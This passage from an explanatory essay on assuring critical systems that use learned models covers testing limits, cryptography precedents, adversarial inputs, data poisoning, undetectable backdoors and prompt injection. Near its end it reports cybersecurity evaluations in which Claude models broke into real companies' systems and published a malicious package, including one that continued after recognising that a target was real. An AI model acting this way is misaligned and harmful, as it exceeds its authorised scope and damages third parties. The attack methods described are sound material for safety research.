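All of these calculations assume that the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive in use. Such a sample is difficult to obtain even when the only concern is accidental failure, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that using a system "randomly" does not produce one. The assumption fails when an attacker deliberately searches for unusual inputs.

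Suppose a component contains a backdoor that opens when the input includes one particular 64-bit number, which is about the size of eight typed characters. There are 2⁶⁴, or roughly 18 billion billion, such numbers. A tester who tries a billion random ones every second would need about 585 years, on average, to find the right one.

After one year, that tester would have run about 30 million billion tests and would almost certainly have seen no failure. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate on random inputs would be below one in ten million billion, far better than aviation requires. That conclusion would be correct, but someone who knows the number needs only one attempt, and the attack works every time. Adding one bit to the trigger doubles the tester's work without making the attack any harder.

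If a programmer had written the backdoor as a line of code that compares the input with a fixed number, a reviewer who reached that line could have found it in seconds. Training can plant such a trigger in a learned model without leaving a line of code for a reviewer to read.

Security teams aim their tests at likely weaknesses, which finds many more flaws than random inputs would. But the 3/n rule holds only for random samples, so it does not apply to these tests. A failed attack therefore leaves a model's security unknown, as Anderson concluded about systems tested by tiger teams. The rule also fails if a component behaves differently during testing, as some models may if they can detect it.

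### Where testing works well

Testing is very good at finding common faults. Butler and Finelli reproduce data on a program that still failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair, a failure rate that confidence in the design would not have revealed. The rate fell to 0.26% after the third repair and 0.08% after the sixth.

Tests are also good for comparing versions, as long as both fail often enough to measure. If one version of a model fails on 2% of inputs and another on 1%, 5,000 random inputs will produce about 100 failures from the first and 50 from the second, a gap too large to be luck. Butler and Finelli note that this stops working for extremely reliable systems, because neither version would fail during any feasible test. An experiment therefore cannot show which of two methods is better at producing software that fails once in a billion hours.

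For highly critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby give testing the supporting role of checking the assumptions behind the analysis. An analysis of a braking program may assume that a wheel sensor reports speed within a hundredth of a second. A test can check whether the sensor does so, which an analyst cannot learn from reading the program.

Testing can support a modest claim by itself. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite British nuclear guidance that never allowed plant designers to assume safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 realistic tests without a failure are enough to support a claim of that failure rate. Testing can support stricter claims about programs that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that about 16 months of testing could show that a program meets their very strict limit if it acts once a day and takes a tenth of a second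 to test, but a flight-control program that acts ten times a second would need more than a million years of testing.

The 3/n rule does not depend on how a component works, so it supports a claim of one failure in 10,000 as well for a learned model as for a handwritten program, as long as no attacker chooses the inputs. The designers then have to build the rest of the system to tolerate that failure rate.

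## Do critical systems already rely on things nobody fully understands?

Critical systems already rely on things nobody fully understands. Hospitals give patients drugs whose workings are partly unknown, airlines rely on pilots whose thinking nobody can inspect, and banks protect payments with encryption that depends on unproven mathematical assumptions. Demanding that learned models be understood can therefore look like a double standard, and it is fair to ask what justifies it.

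### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued against the proposal that hospitals should prefer a simple model to a more accurate one that nobody can explain. He said this standard comes from fields like structural engineering, where people know the causes well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand. Medical knowledge is much less complete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Doctors are justified in using such drugs because trials show that they work.

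London adds that doctors have harmed patients by acting on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually showed that it did not.

London's hardest case is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. Its developers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London argues that the network was right about who dies under standard care, as it was trained to be, and that the error would have been to use it to decide who needs care most. He concludes that regulators should limit each model to the specific tasks for which trials have shown it to be accurate. That seems right, but the developers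 noticed the asthma pattern in a readable model trained on the same data, and accuracy figures alone would not have revealed it.

Maya Krishnan, also a philosopher, went further in *Against Interpretability* (2020). Krishnan argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people who ask for it usually want something else, such as decisions that are justified or that do not discriminate. Interpretability is only one possible way to achieve these goals, so Krishnan considers it a mistake to treat opacity itself as the problem. Often the goals can be pursued directly. A bank can check for discrimination by comparing its model's decisions across groups and looking for bias in the training data, without explaining how the model computes anything.

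Critical systems need assurance, and if trials can supply enough of it, an explanation of the mechanism is optional. But trials can miss rare harms, as general anaesthesia shows. Anaesthetists have used it since 1846, and researchers still disagree about how the drugs abolish consciousness. Halothane, introduced in 1956, turned out to cause severe liver damage in roughly one patient in 30,000. At that rate, a trial with 3,000 patients would have had only about a 10% chance of including even one case. Doctors recognised the danger after halothane had been used in very many operations, and newer drugs have largely replaced it.

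Relying on anaesthesia is tolerable partly because an anaesthetist watches the patient's oxygen, breathing and heartbeat throughout and can change the dose at once. It also helps that nobody is trying to make the drug fail.

Some philosophers think London asks too little even in medicine. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity is a problem when it makes it hard to ensure that a model will work on new patients or prevents doctors from making good decisions with the model's help. A model that is right 90% of the time may not help a doctor much if the doctor cannot tell which answers are wrong. A review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act alone, but not against all medical AI that nobody can explain.

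### Pilots, processors and bought-in software

Airlines judge pilots by medical checks, licences and hours in simulators. They put two in the cockpit and assume that both want to survive the flight. That assumption failed in March 2015, when the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The captain could not get back in through the reinforced door, which airlines had adopted after September 2001 to stop hijackers. European regulators then recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times.

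Relying on more than one person is a sensible response to an opaque component, because a stroke, a bribe or a grudge usually affects one person at a time. People can also go to prison for what they do, and everyone has a lifetime of practice predicting how others will behave. Pilots are trusted in the security engineer's sense, meaning that the system's safety depends on them, and the evidence that they are trustworthy comes from these facts rather than from neuroscience.

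Processors are a better precedent for the critics of learned models than for their defenders. To save time, a modern processor guesses what a program will do next and starts on it early, discarding the work if the guess was wrong. In January 2018 researchers disclosed two families of attack on this shortcut, Spectre and Meltdown. Meltdown works roughly as follows:

1. A program asks for a byte of memory that it has no right to read.
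2. Before the processor has enforced the ban, it uses the byte's value to fetch one of 256 entries in the program's own table.
3. The processor then enforces the ban and discards the result, but the entry it fetched stays in fast memory.
4. The program times how long each of the 256 entries takes to load. The quick one reveals the byte.

Meltdown affected most Intel processors of the previous two decades. Billions of people had used such chips without trouble, and textbooks explained the design shortcut it exploited. The chips computed the right answers, but their specifications did not cover what timing might reveal. Long use was excellent evidence that the chips calculated correctly, but it provided almost no evidence about whether their timing leaked data. Operating systems could block Meltdown with an update that reduced speed somewhat, but Spectre, a related flaw, took years of piecemeal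 repairs.

Engineers are more careful with bought software that they cannot inspect. Bloomfield and Rushby note that their approach to learned models closely resembles older methods for using commercial off-the-shelf software and "software of uncertain pedigree" in critical systems. The maker of an infusion pump might let a commercial operating system draw the screen, while a small controller that engineers have examined limits the dose. The designers justify using the operating system by assuming that it will fail and designing the pump to stay safe when it does.

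Buyers don't always take that precaution. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that runs in the core of Windows, with full control over each machine. The copies all failed together, crashing about 8.5 million computers, including many at hospitals and airlines.

### Why people trust unproved cryptography

Cryptography is the most interesting precedent, because it is where security engineers themselves rely on something that nobody has proved. RSA, a method from 1977, is a good example. The owner of a key multiplies two large prime numbers, publishes the product N and keeps the primes secret. To sign a message, which the computer treats as a number m, the owner calculates

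signature = mᵈ

and anyone can check that

signatureᵉ = m

where e is public, d is private, and every result is the remainder after division by N. Suppose N is 33, e is 3 and d is 7. The signature on 4 is 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 16. To check it, anyone can calculate 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4.

Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work out that d is 7. Real values of N have 617 digits or more, and nobody has published a practical way to split them or proved that no such way exists. A proof that every method is slow would also show that P does not equal NP, which is still an open problem.

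The unknown in RSA is very different from the unknown in a learned model. People can explain every step of RSA, but one claim about it, short enough to state in a sentence, remains unproved. For many other schemes, cryptographers have proved that anyone who breaks the scheme can also solve a particular mathematical problem, so they only have to worry about whether that problem is hard to solve.

The evidence that these problems are hard is that many able people have failed to solve them. This differs only in degree from the failures of the tiger teams, which Anderson thought proved nothing. But cryptographers around the world have attacked the same few problems for decades, success brings fame, and anyone can check a claimed factorisation by multiplying. Cryptographers also attack one another's claims. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes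 an algorithm that would have threatened much of the newest cryptography, but three other researchers proved in August that it could not work. The MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR, in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), that attacks by the best AI models are the only thing that would make people trust cryptography more.

The effort spent attacking a system is a better measure of its exposure than time. By the n / (n + t) formula, an observer who knew only that RSA had lasted 49 years would give it even odds of lasting another 49. But the formula assumes that attackers work at a steady pace, and in 2026 the effort rose sharply. If AI agents put as much effort into factoring in one year as people did in the previous 49, RSA would have even odds of lasting through that one year.

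### What happened to the assumptions in 2026

Some of the year's results did not undermine any assumption. In September Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an RSA challenge number of 862 bits, and sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one of 896 bits. The record had been 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) explains that coding agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, so they made a known method faster. Cook's *New RSA number factored* puts the strength of an 862-bit key at 74 bits, meaning it takes about 2⁷⁴ operations to break. The usual estimate for a 2,048-bit key, the minimum for websites since 2014, is 2¹¹², about 275 billion times as many. Weis warned, however, that many organisations could now break the 1,024-bit keys that some old equipment still uses.

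Another result contradicted cryptographers' general belief that forging an RSA signature was as hard as factoring N. The toy key shows why that belief might be false. Its signature on 2 is 29, and 29 × 29 = 841, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by N. That remainder is the signature on 4, so someone who can persuade the owner to sign 2 can forge a signature on 4 without knowing the private number. Researchers in San Diego and France developed a far more elaborate attack, in which an attacker collects a huge number of signatures on chosen numbers and can then forge one on any message. According to Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026), the attack took them the equivalent of 1,380 years on one processor core for a 1,024-bit key, whereas factoring the key would take at least 500,000 years.

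Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that the attack cuts the work for a 2,048-bit key from 2¹¹² operations to 2⁹⁰. If the running time grows in proportion, that is still about 46 billion core-years. Most RSA signatures are not exposed in practice, because the software surrounds the message with a fixed pattern, called padding, before signing it, and does not sign raw numbers sent by an attacker. Systems that do sign raw numbers are exposed, including some hardware security modules and Privacy Pass, which Apple and Cloudflare use to check visitors without identifying them. An attacker would need almost nine trillion tokens to break Privacy Pass, and most operators change their keys regularly.

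The San Diego and French researchers used no AI for that attack. By November they had worked with Google DeepMind, whose AI agents made the best attack on 1,024-bit keys 1,600 times more efficient. The Russian report *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) says the researchers also showed that padding stops helping if the attacker controls about half of the padded block. In a typical 2,048-bit web signature, only about an eighth of the block depends on the message, and the report describes keys of that size or larger as safe from the new results.

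A large quantum computer would break RSA, so engineers have started to replace it with post-quantum schemes. Many of these depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In July Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had found an unexploited symmetry in the lattice behind HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had been open to public review since 2023. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the resulting attack roughly halves HAWK's strength in bits, but that nobody had deployed HAWK and the attack does not transfer to Falcon, a related scheme that is becoming a standard.

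At the end of November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for the kind of lattice problem that underlies ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standards. The algorithm beats older methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. According to a review group of cryptographers quoted in IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026), even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest standard versions. Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* notes that the algorithm does not affect SLH-DSA, a signature standard that does not use lattices. Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, that the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the compact kind that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. Three companion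 papers raised its confidence in the bulkier, unstructured kind.

The refutations that most surprised theorists had little direct effect on security. According to the 3SUM hypothesis, finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes essentially n² steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponent to 1.9992 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026). For a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps, before counting overhead, and no widely deployed encryption scheme depends on 3SUM.

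None is based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis either. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve the logic problem 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, but OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October. However, IT-Administrator mentions new attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's refutation, run on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time. The review group still recommends moving to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, at the highest security level each application can support.

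The discovery that may matter most for deployed systems is still secret. On December 2 the NSA warned of recent discoveries that affect cryptography now in use. In *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, Mozilla says it understands that there has been a substantial non-quantum advance against at least one widely deployed public-key system. The suspected system is P-256, a standard elliptic curve. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that slightly over half of new web certificates contain a P-256 key. Google and Mozilla are abandoning such certificates, though nobody has publicly shown a practical break. Mozilla does not believe that the larger curve P-384 or 4,096-bit RSA is at immediate risk. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether someone has broken an assumption or found a faster way to use a known method.

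This exposes a weakness in the argument from public attack, which covers only what public attackers know. IBM and the NSA knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack on ciphers, more than a decade before academics published it. Still, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green says that AI has become good at cryptanalysis at the ideal moment, while the world is choosing new schemes, and that the problems that survive its attacks may deserve real confidence.

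### Would a learned model meet the same conditions?

People tolerate these unknowns because of some combination of a narrow interface, failures that don't all happen at once, a long history of use, an available replacement and someone to hold responsible. No precedent has all five. Learned models have some of them, and which ones depends heavily on how people use the model.

An RSA program takes a number and returns a number. A model that reads mammograms is nearly as confined, since it takes an image and returns a score. But a language model that reads email and runs commands can receive almost any text and do whatever its account permits.

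Firefox's preferred way of setting up a secure connection combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM, so an eavesdropper has to break both. Two copies of a learned model give no such protection, because with the same weights they make the same mistakes. Two models from different companies might do better, but they learn from much of the same text, so someone would have to measure how often they fail together.

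Popular large language models quickly accumulate a record of use, but developers replace them within months, so each record soon goes out of date. Cryptographers also know exactly what would count as a break, whereas nobody has written down a claim about a language model that attackers could spend decades trying to refute.

Learned models look best when judged by how easily they can be replaced. A company can often switch to another model in an afternoon, while the NSA warns that some hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. But the other model is also opaque and may have the same weakness. A hospital has a real fallback only if it has kept its radiologists.

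Unlike a pilot, who can lose a licence, a model is not deterred by penalties, so its developer or operator has to be held responsible for what it does. That requires records that show what went wrong and who decided to rely on the model.

### The cost of refusing

Alex John London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because patients suffer when hospitals turn down a more accurate tool. There is now good evidence that this can happen. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly divided about 106,000 women having breast screening into two groups. In one group, a learned model marked suspicious areas and decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. Radiologists found 338 cancers in that group and 262 in the other, and their reading workload was 44% lower with the model. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. But a hospital that waited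 for an explanation of the model would have missed about 1.4 cancers for every 1,000 women, unless it had a model people could understand that worked as well. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that building such a model is often possible.

The argument is strong here because the benefit is large enough to measure and radiologists still read every scan. It is weaker when the main danger is rare or deliberate. Suppose an opaque controller would prevent five deaths a year in ordinary accidents, but might contain a flaw that lets an attacker kill 1,000 people at once. If the chance of an attack is 1% a year, the controller would cause an average of ten deaths a year, twice as many as it prevents. If the chance is 0.1%, it would cause an average of one, and refusing it would be a mistake. Engineers can confirm the five prevented deaths in a trial, but they can't use the trial to determine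 which chance of attack is right.

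## What is different about learned models?

Plenty of ordinary software is opaque in practice. A bank may depend on a payments program whose programmers retired decades ago and whose documentation is lost. But if the program holds back every payment above $10,000, some line of its code compares the amount with 10,000. A patient engineer can find that line, work out what it does and change it. A learned model that holds back suspicious payments has no such line, and its developers usually could not have written one.

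### A specification made of examples

People use learned models largely for tasks they cannot specify. For example, nobody can define a photograph of a car in terms of pixel values. So developers collect photographs, label the ones that contain cars, and use training to find weights that reproduce the labels. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that these examples are the component's specification, replacing the written one that an ordinary component would have.

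Such a specification is always incomplete. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 255, so the number of possible pictures has about 7,400 digits. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of pictures this size, has 50,000 for training. For all other pictures, developers have to assume that the model behaves smoothly, so that an input between two training examples gets an answer between theirs. The committee says that safety depends on this assumption and that some learning algorithms make it hard to satisfy.

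Examples can also fit more than one rule. The committee mentions a model that was meant to tell bears from dogs but treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. The bears in its examples presumably tended to stand in snow, so the labels fitted both a rule about the animal and a rule about the background, and the examples didn't show which one the developers wanted. A written specification can have gaps too, as Meltdown showed, but engineers can at least read it and argue about what is missing.

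### When conditions change

A learned model usually makes more errors in conditions unlike its training data. The National Academies describe a drone controller, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily beat the controller.

Errors can rise even when every individual case is familiar. Training minimises the average error, so it tends to accept mistakes on rare cases in exchange for accuracy on common ones. Suppose a model for reading scans is wrong on 1% of common cases and 20% of rare ones. At the university hospital that supplied the training data, 5% of cases are rare, so the overall error rate is

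0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

At a hospital for military veterans, the same kinds of case make up 40% of the total, and the error rate is

0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 20% = 8.6%

The model is the same at both hospitals, but a careful test at the first would have produced a figure that was correct there and badly wrong for the second.

Designers can add a detector that flags inputs unlike the training data. But the detector usually depends on learning too, and a learned model tends to represent only the features that mattered for its training task, so the detector may miss an unfamiliar object that differs in other ways. Developers can test the detector on unfamiliar objects they have collected, but they cannot check before deployment that these resemble the ones that will appear later.

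The committee found that today's learned components do not meet the standards for safety-critical systems. The statistical methods behind them give too little weight to rare events, so nobody can guarantee that the components will work equally well in all their intended conditions. The committee wants developers to redesign the components to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout those conditions. One approach is to divide the conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a crosswalk in the rain, and set a separate accuracy target for each.

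Models have improved since 2025, but a higher average score does not refute this finding, because a car's vision model could be right 99.9% of the time and still miss most wheelchair users at night. The finding is about components, and the committee does not conclude that critical systems must avoid them. It expects designers to plan for the errors, for example by making a car slow down until it can identify the object ahead.

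### How an attacker finds a harmful change

Rare failures matter more when someone is looking for them, and the way learned models work gives attackers an efficient way to look. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and an attacker can use the same calculation to adjust the input. The attacker leaves the weights alone, calculates how the error would change if each number in a picture went up slightly, and moves every number a little in the direction that increases the error:

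new value = old value + small step × sign of (change in error per unit change in value)

The gradient is the full list of these rates of change. The altered picture is an adversarial input, one that an attacker has chosen to make the model give a wrong or harmful output.

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google explained why tiny changes can have such large effects. A very simple model might multiply each of the 3,072 numbers in a small picture by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, add up the results to get a score, and report a stop sign if the score is above zero. If a picture scores 20, an attacker can lower every number that has a positive weight by 1 and raise every number that has a negative weight by 1. The numbers run from 0 to 255, so nobody would see the difference. But each change lowers the score by 0.01, and 3,072 of them lower it by 30.72, to about −11, so the model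 no longer reports a stop sign.

If changes of the same size went in random directions, most would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55. A tester who added random noise to the picture would find the model very stable and would have almost no chance of discovering the harmful combination.

A real network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but it behaves much like one over small changes to its input, just as ARC's ten-weight network reduced to a simple formula within each region. Attackers therefore take several small steps, recalculating the gradient after each. They do not always need the model's weights, because an input that fools one model often fools another with similar training. Researchers have also fooled vision systems without altering the image file, by putting stickers on real objects.

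RobustBench, a public benchmark, measures how well image models withstand such attacks. Its best-known test uses the CIFAR-10 pictures and lets the attacker change each pixel value by about 3% of its range. Ordinary models classify well over 95% of the unaltered pictures correctly. Under attack, even models specially trained to resist had not got much above 70% when the National Academies reported in 2025. Mathematical proofs can guarantee that some kinds of small change will not fool a model, but the National Academies committee says these methods are very restrictive and do not scale to large networks.

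A programmer can often repair a security flaw in ordinary software by correcting a few lines. But an attacker who hides a stop sign from a learned model exploits the same weights that the model uses to recognise the sign. Retraining the model on adversarial inputs helps, but usually makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures.

### A few hundred bad documents

Attackers can also interfere with training by poisoning, which means planting text to change what a model learns. They can do this because language models learn from huge amounts of text from the web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models are harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more of it.

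In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. They wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

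The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1%, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. The paper suggests that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

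The same pattern appeared with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and with one that made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In both cases, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, and the largest of these models were much smaller than today's leading ones. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the English-to-German backdoor. So it remains uncertain whether a few hundred documents could plant lasting, subtle sabotage in a leading model. But developers cannot rely on the quantity of clean text to protect them, and they cannot read it all. The 13-billion-parameter models trained on about 260 billion word pieces, which would take one person roughly 1,500 years to read without a break.

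### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Poisoned data may leave statistical traces in a model that a defender can look for. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest company that controls the whole training process can hide a backdoor much better. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company can get any application approved by altering a few unimportant digits in it, and it sells this service to applicants.

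One way to build such a backdoor is to use digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a part to the model that treats the least important digits of each input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise, as happens on practically every input, it gives its normal answer. A real signature is too long to fit in the last digits of a loan amount, but it fits easily in the last digits of a photograph's pixel values.

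The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which this model differs from an honestly trained one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but nearly all modern cryptography depends on them. The construction works with any secure signature scheme, so if RSA were broken, it would still work with others.

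Ordinary software can contain the same kind of backdoor. The one in xz responded only to commands that its owner had signed, so outside testing would not have triggered it. Investigators could still take the program apart and see what it did. Someone inspecting the weights of the bank's model might likewise notice the part that checks signatures, even though they could not produce an input to activate it.

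Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that stays hidden even from people who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random numbers that don't change during training. The company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data but chooses the random numbers itself. These numbers pass every efficient test of randomness but contain a secret pattern that reverses the model's answer when added to an input. The constants in Dual_EC_DRBG raised a similar problem, because they looked arbitrary but the people who chose them may have known that they weren't.

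That proof needs stronger assumptions. For one type of network, it assumes that certain problems about arbitrary lattices are hard. Anthropic's November 2026 results lowered its confidence only in structured lattices, so they do not undermine this assumption. For another type, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a hidden group of people who all know one another in a large crowd where acquaintances are otherwise random.

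*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that the lattice backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, because an outsider without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs that are at least as strong. The paper then constructs a more powerful backdoor for a class of deep networks that begin with a fixed layer of random weights. The backdoor's owner can take any input and find a different one that the model treats as almost identical, which outsiders cannot do efficiently.

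In this case the backdoored weights and the honestly trained ones follow almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power would barely help anyone tell them apart. Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody knows where they are. Whether the model has a backdoor therefore depends on what its trainer knows, which no examination of the weights could reliably reveal. A buyer would need evidence of how the trainer chose the random numbers.

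*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends provable undetectability to the many-layered image classifiers used in practice, assuming a related statistical problem is hard. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but it depends on a method of scrambling programs that Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical.

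Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers correctly except on some inputs. To calculate x + y safely, the user picks a random number u, has the program calculate x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. Because u is random, the program is unlikely to receive a bad input that an attacker has prepared. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer.

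The trick works because addition has a known structure, which lets the user break one question into several random ones. The proofs in the 2024 paper likewise require the correct answers to follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern. Nobody knows of such a pattern for recognising pedestrians.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Language models have another weakness, which an attacker can exploit without changing the weights or the training data. In 2022 the programmer Simon Willison named it prompt injection, after an older attack on databases called SQL injection. In that attack, a visitor to a website types a database command where the site asks for a name, and a carelessly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers solved this by sending their own command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

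Language models have no separate channel for instructions. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the model reads all arrive in one sequence of word pieces, and the same weights process every piece. Developers put special markers between the parts and train the model to ignore orders that appear inside documents. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and they have an effect only because of the training examples. The model's separation of instructions from documents is therefore a learned tendency, which can fail on wording that the examples did not cover.

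Suppose a bank's managers read a language model's summaries of payment requests, and a fraudster sends the bank an invoice with a line of tiny print telling AI systems to describe the payment as routine. The bank regards the invoice as data to be summarised, but if the model follows the instruction, the managers may approve a payment they would otherwise have questioned.

A stricter boundary would get in the way of useful work. If a user asks an assistant to carry out the steps in a colleague's email, the assistant has to follow instructions it finds in a document. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for databases. Training can make successful attacks rarer, but much of the protection has to come from limiting what the model can do.

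### Models that entered real systems

Learned models can also cause harm when nobody is attacking them. Before releasing a Claude model, Anthropic measures its hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, the test machines could reach the internet.

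In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked an outside company, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs. It found three incidents, which it described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later found a fourth:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name, and got into a database of its customer data. The model's written reasoning recognised that the company was real, but it continued the attack.
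- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

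Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

Anthropic's earlier reports on Claude models had described milder cases of two behaviours it later saw in these incidents: interpreting evidence in whatever way let the task continue, and pursuing a task despite possible harm. But neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection. Anthropic had also never tested a model in an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

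Anthropic found the incidents hard to interpret even afterwards. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had repeatedly described the internet as simulated. In September it said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from what they wrote. Its researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the computer outputs from the PyPI run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly identified signs of a real system for about 1% of its actions.

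The researchers also reran parts of the incident with a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. An ordinary program does not become less likely to follow an instruction in this way as it runs.

Anthropic found no single cause. One possible cause is that many of Claude's training exercises really are simulations, so Claude would usually have been right to conclude that it was in one. Anthropic also thinks it was a mistake to omit from Mythos 5's training some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It had weak evidence that these exercises made the model lazy, and it could not confidently predict their other effects.

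Newer models do better, but the behaviour has not disappeared. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. It is hard to estimate real risk from these figures, because the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the models were right when they concluded that it was simulated.

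Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and engineers know how to check whether a machine can reach the internet. But a model that needs the internet for its work cannot be isolated in this way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions in a separate test, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

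## Can a machine-checked proof replace reading and understanding the code?

Learned models also write ordinary software. Unlike a model's weights, this code is something a person could read line by line and understand, but often nobody has. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude, with one engineer supervising, moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside the browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and the job took 11 days. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about eight months of full-time work to read that much code once.

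Formal verification might make reading the code unnecessary. A machine checks a mathematical proof that the program meets a specification for every input covered. The argument for small components assumed that people would have to do the reasoning, but a machine can check far longer chains of reasoning than people can.

### The parts of a proof

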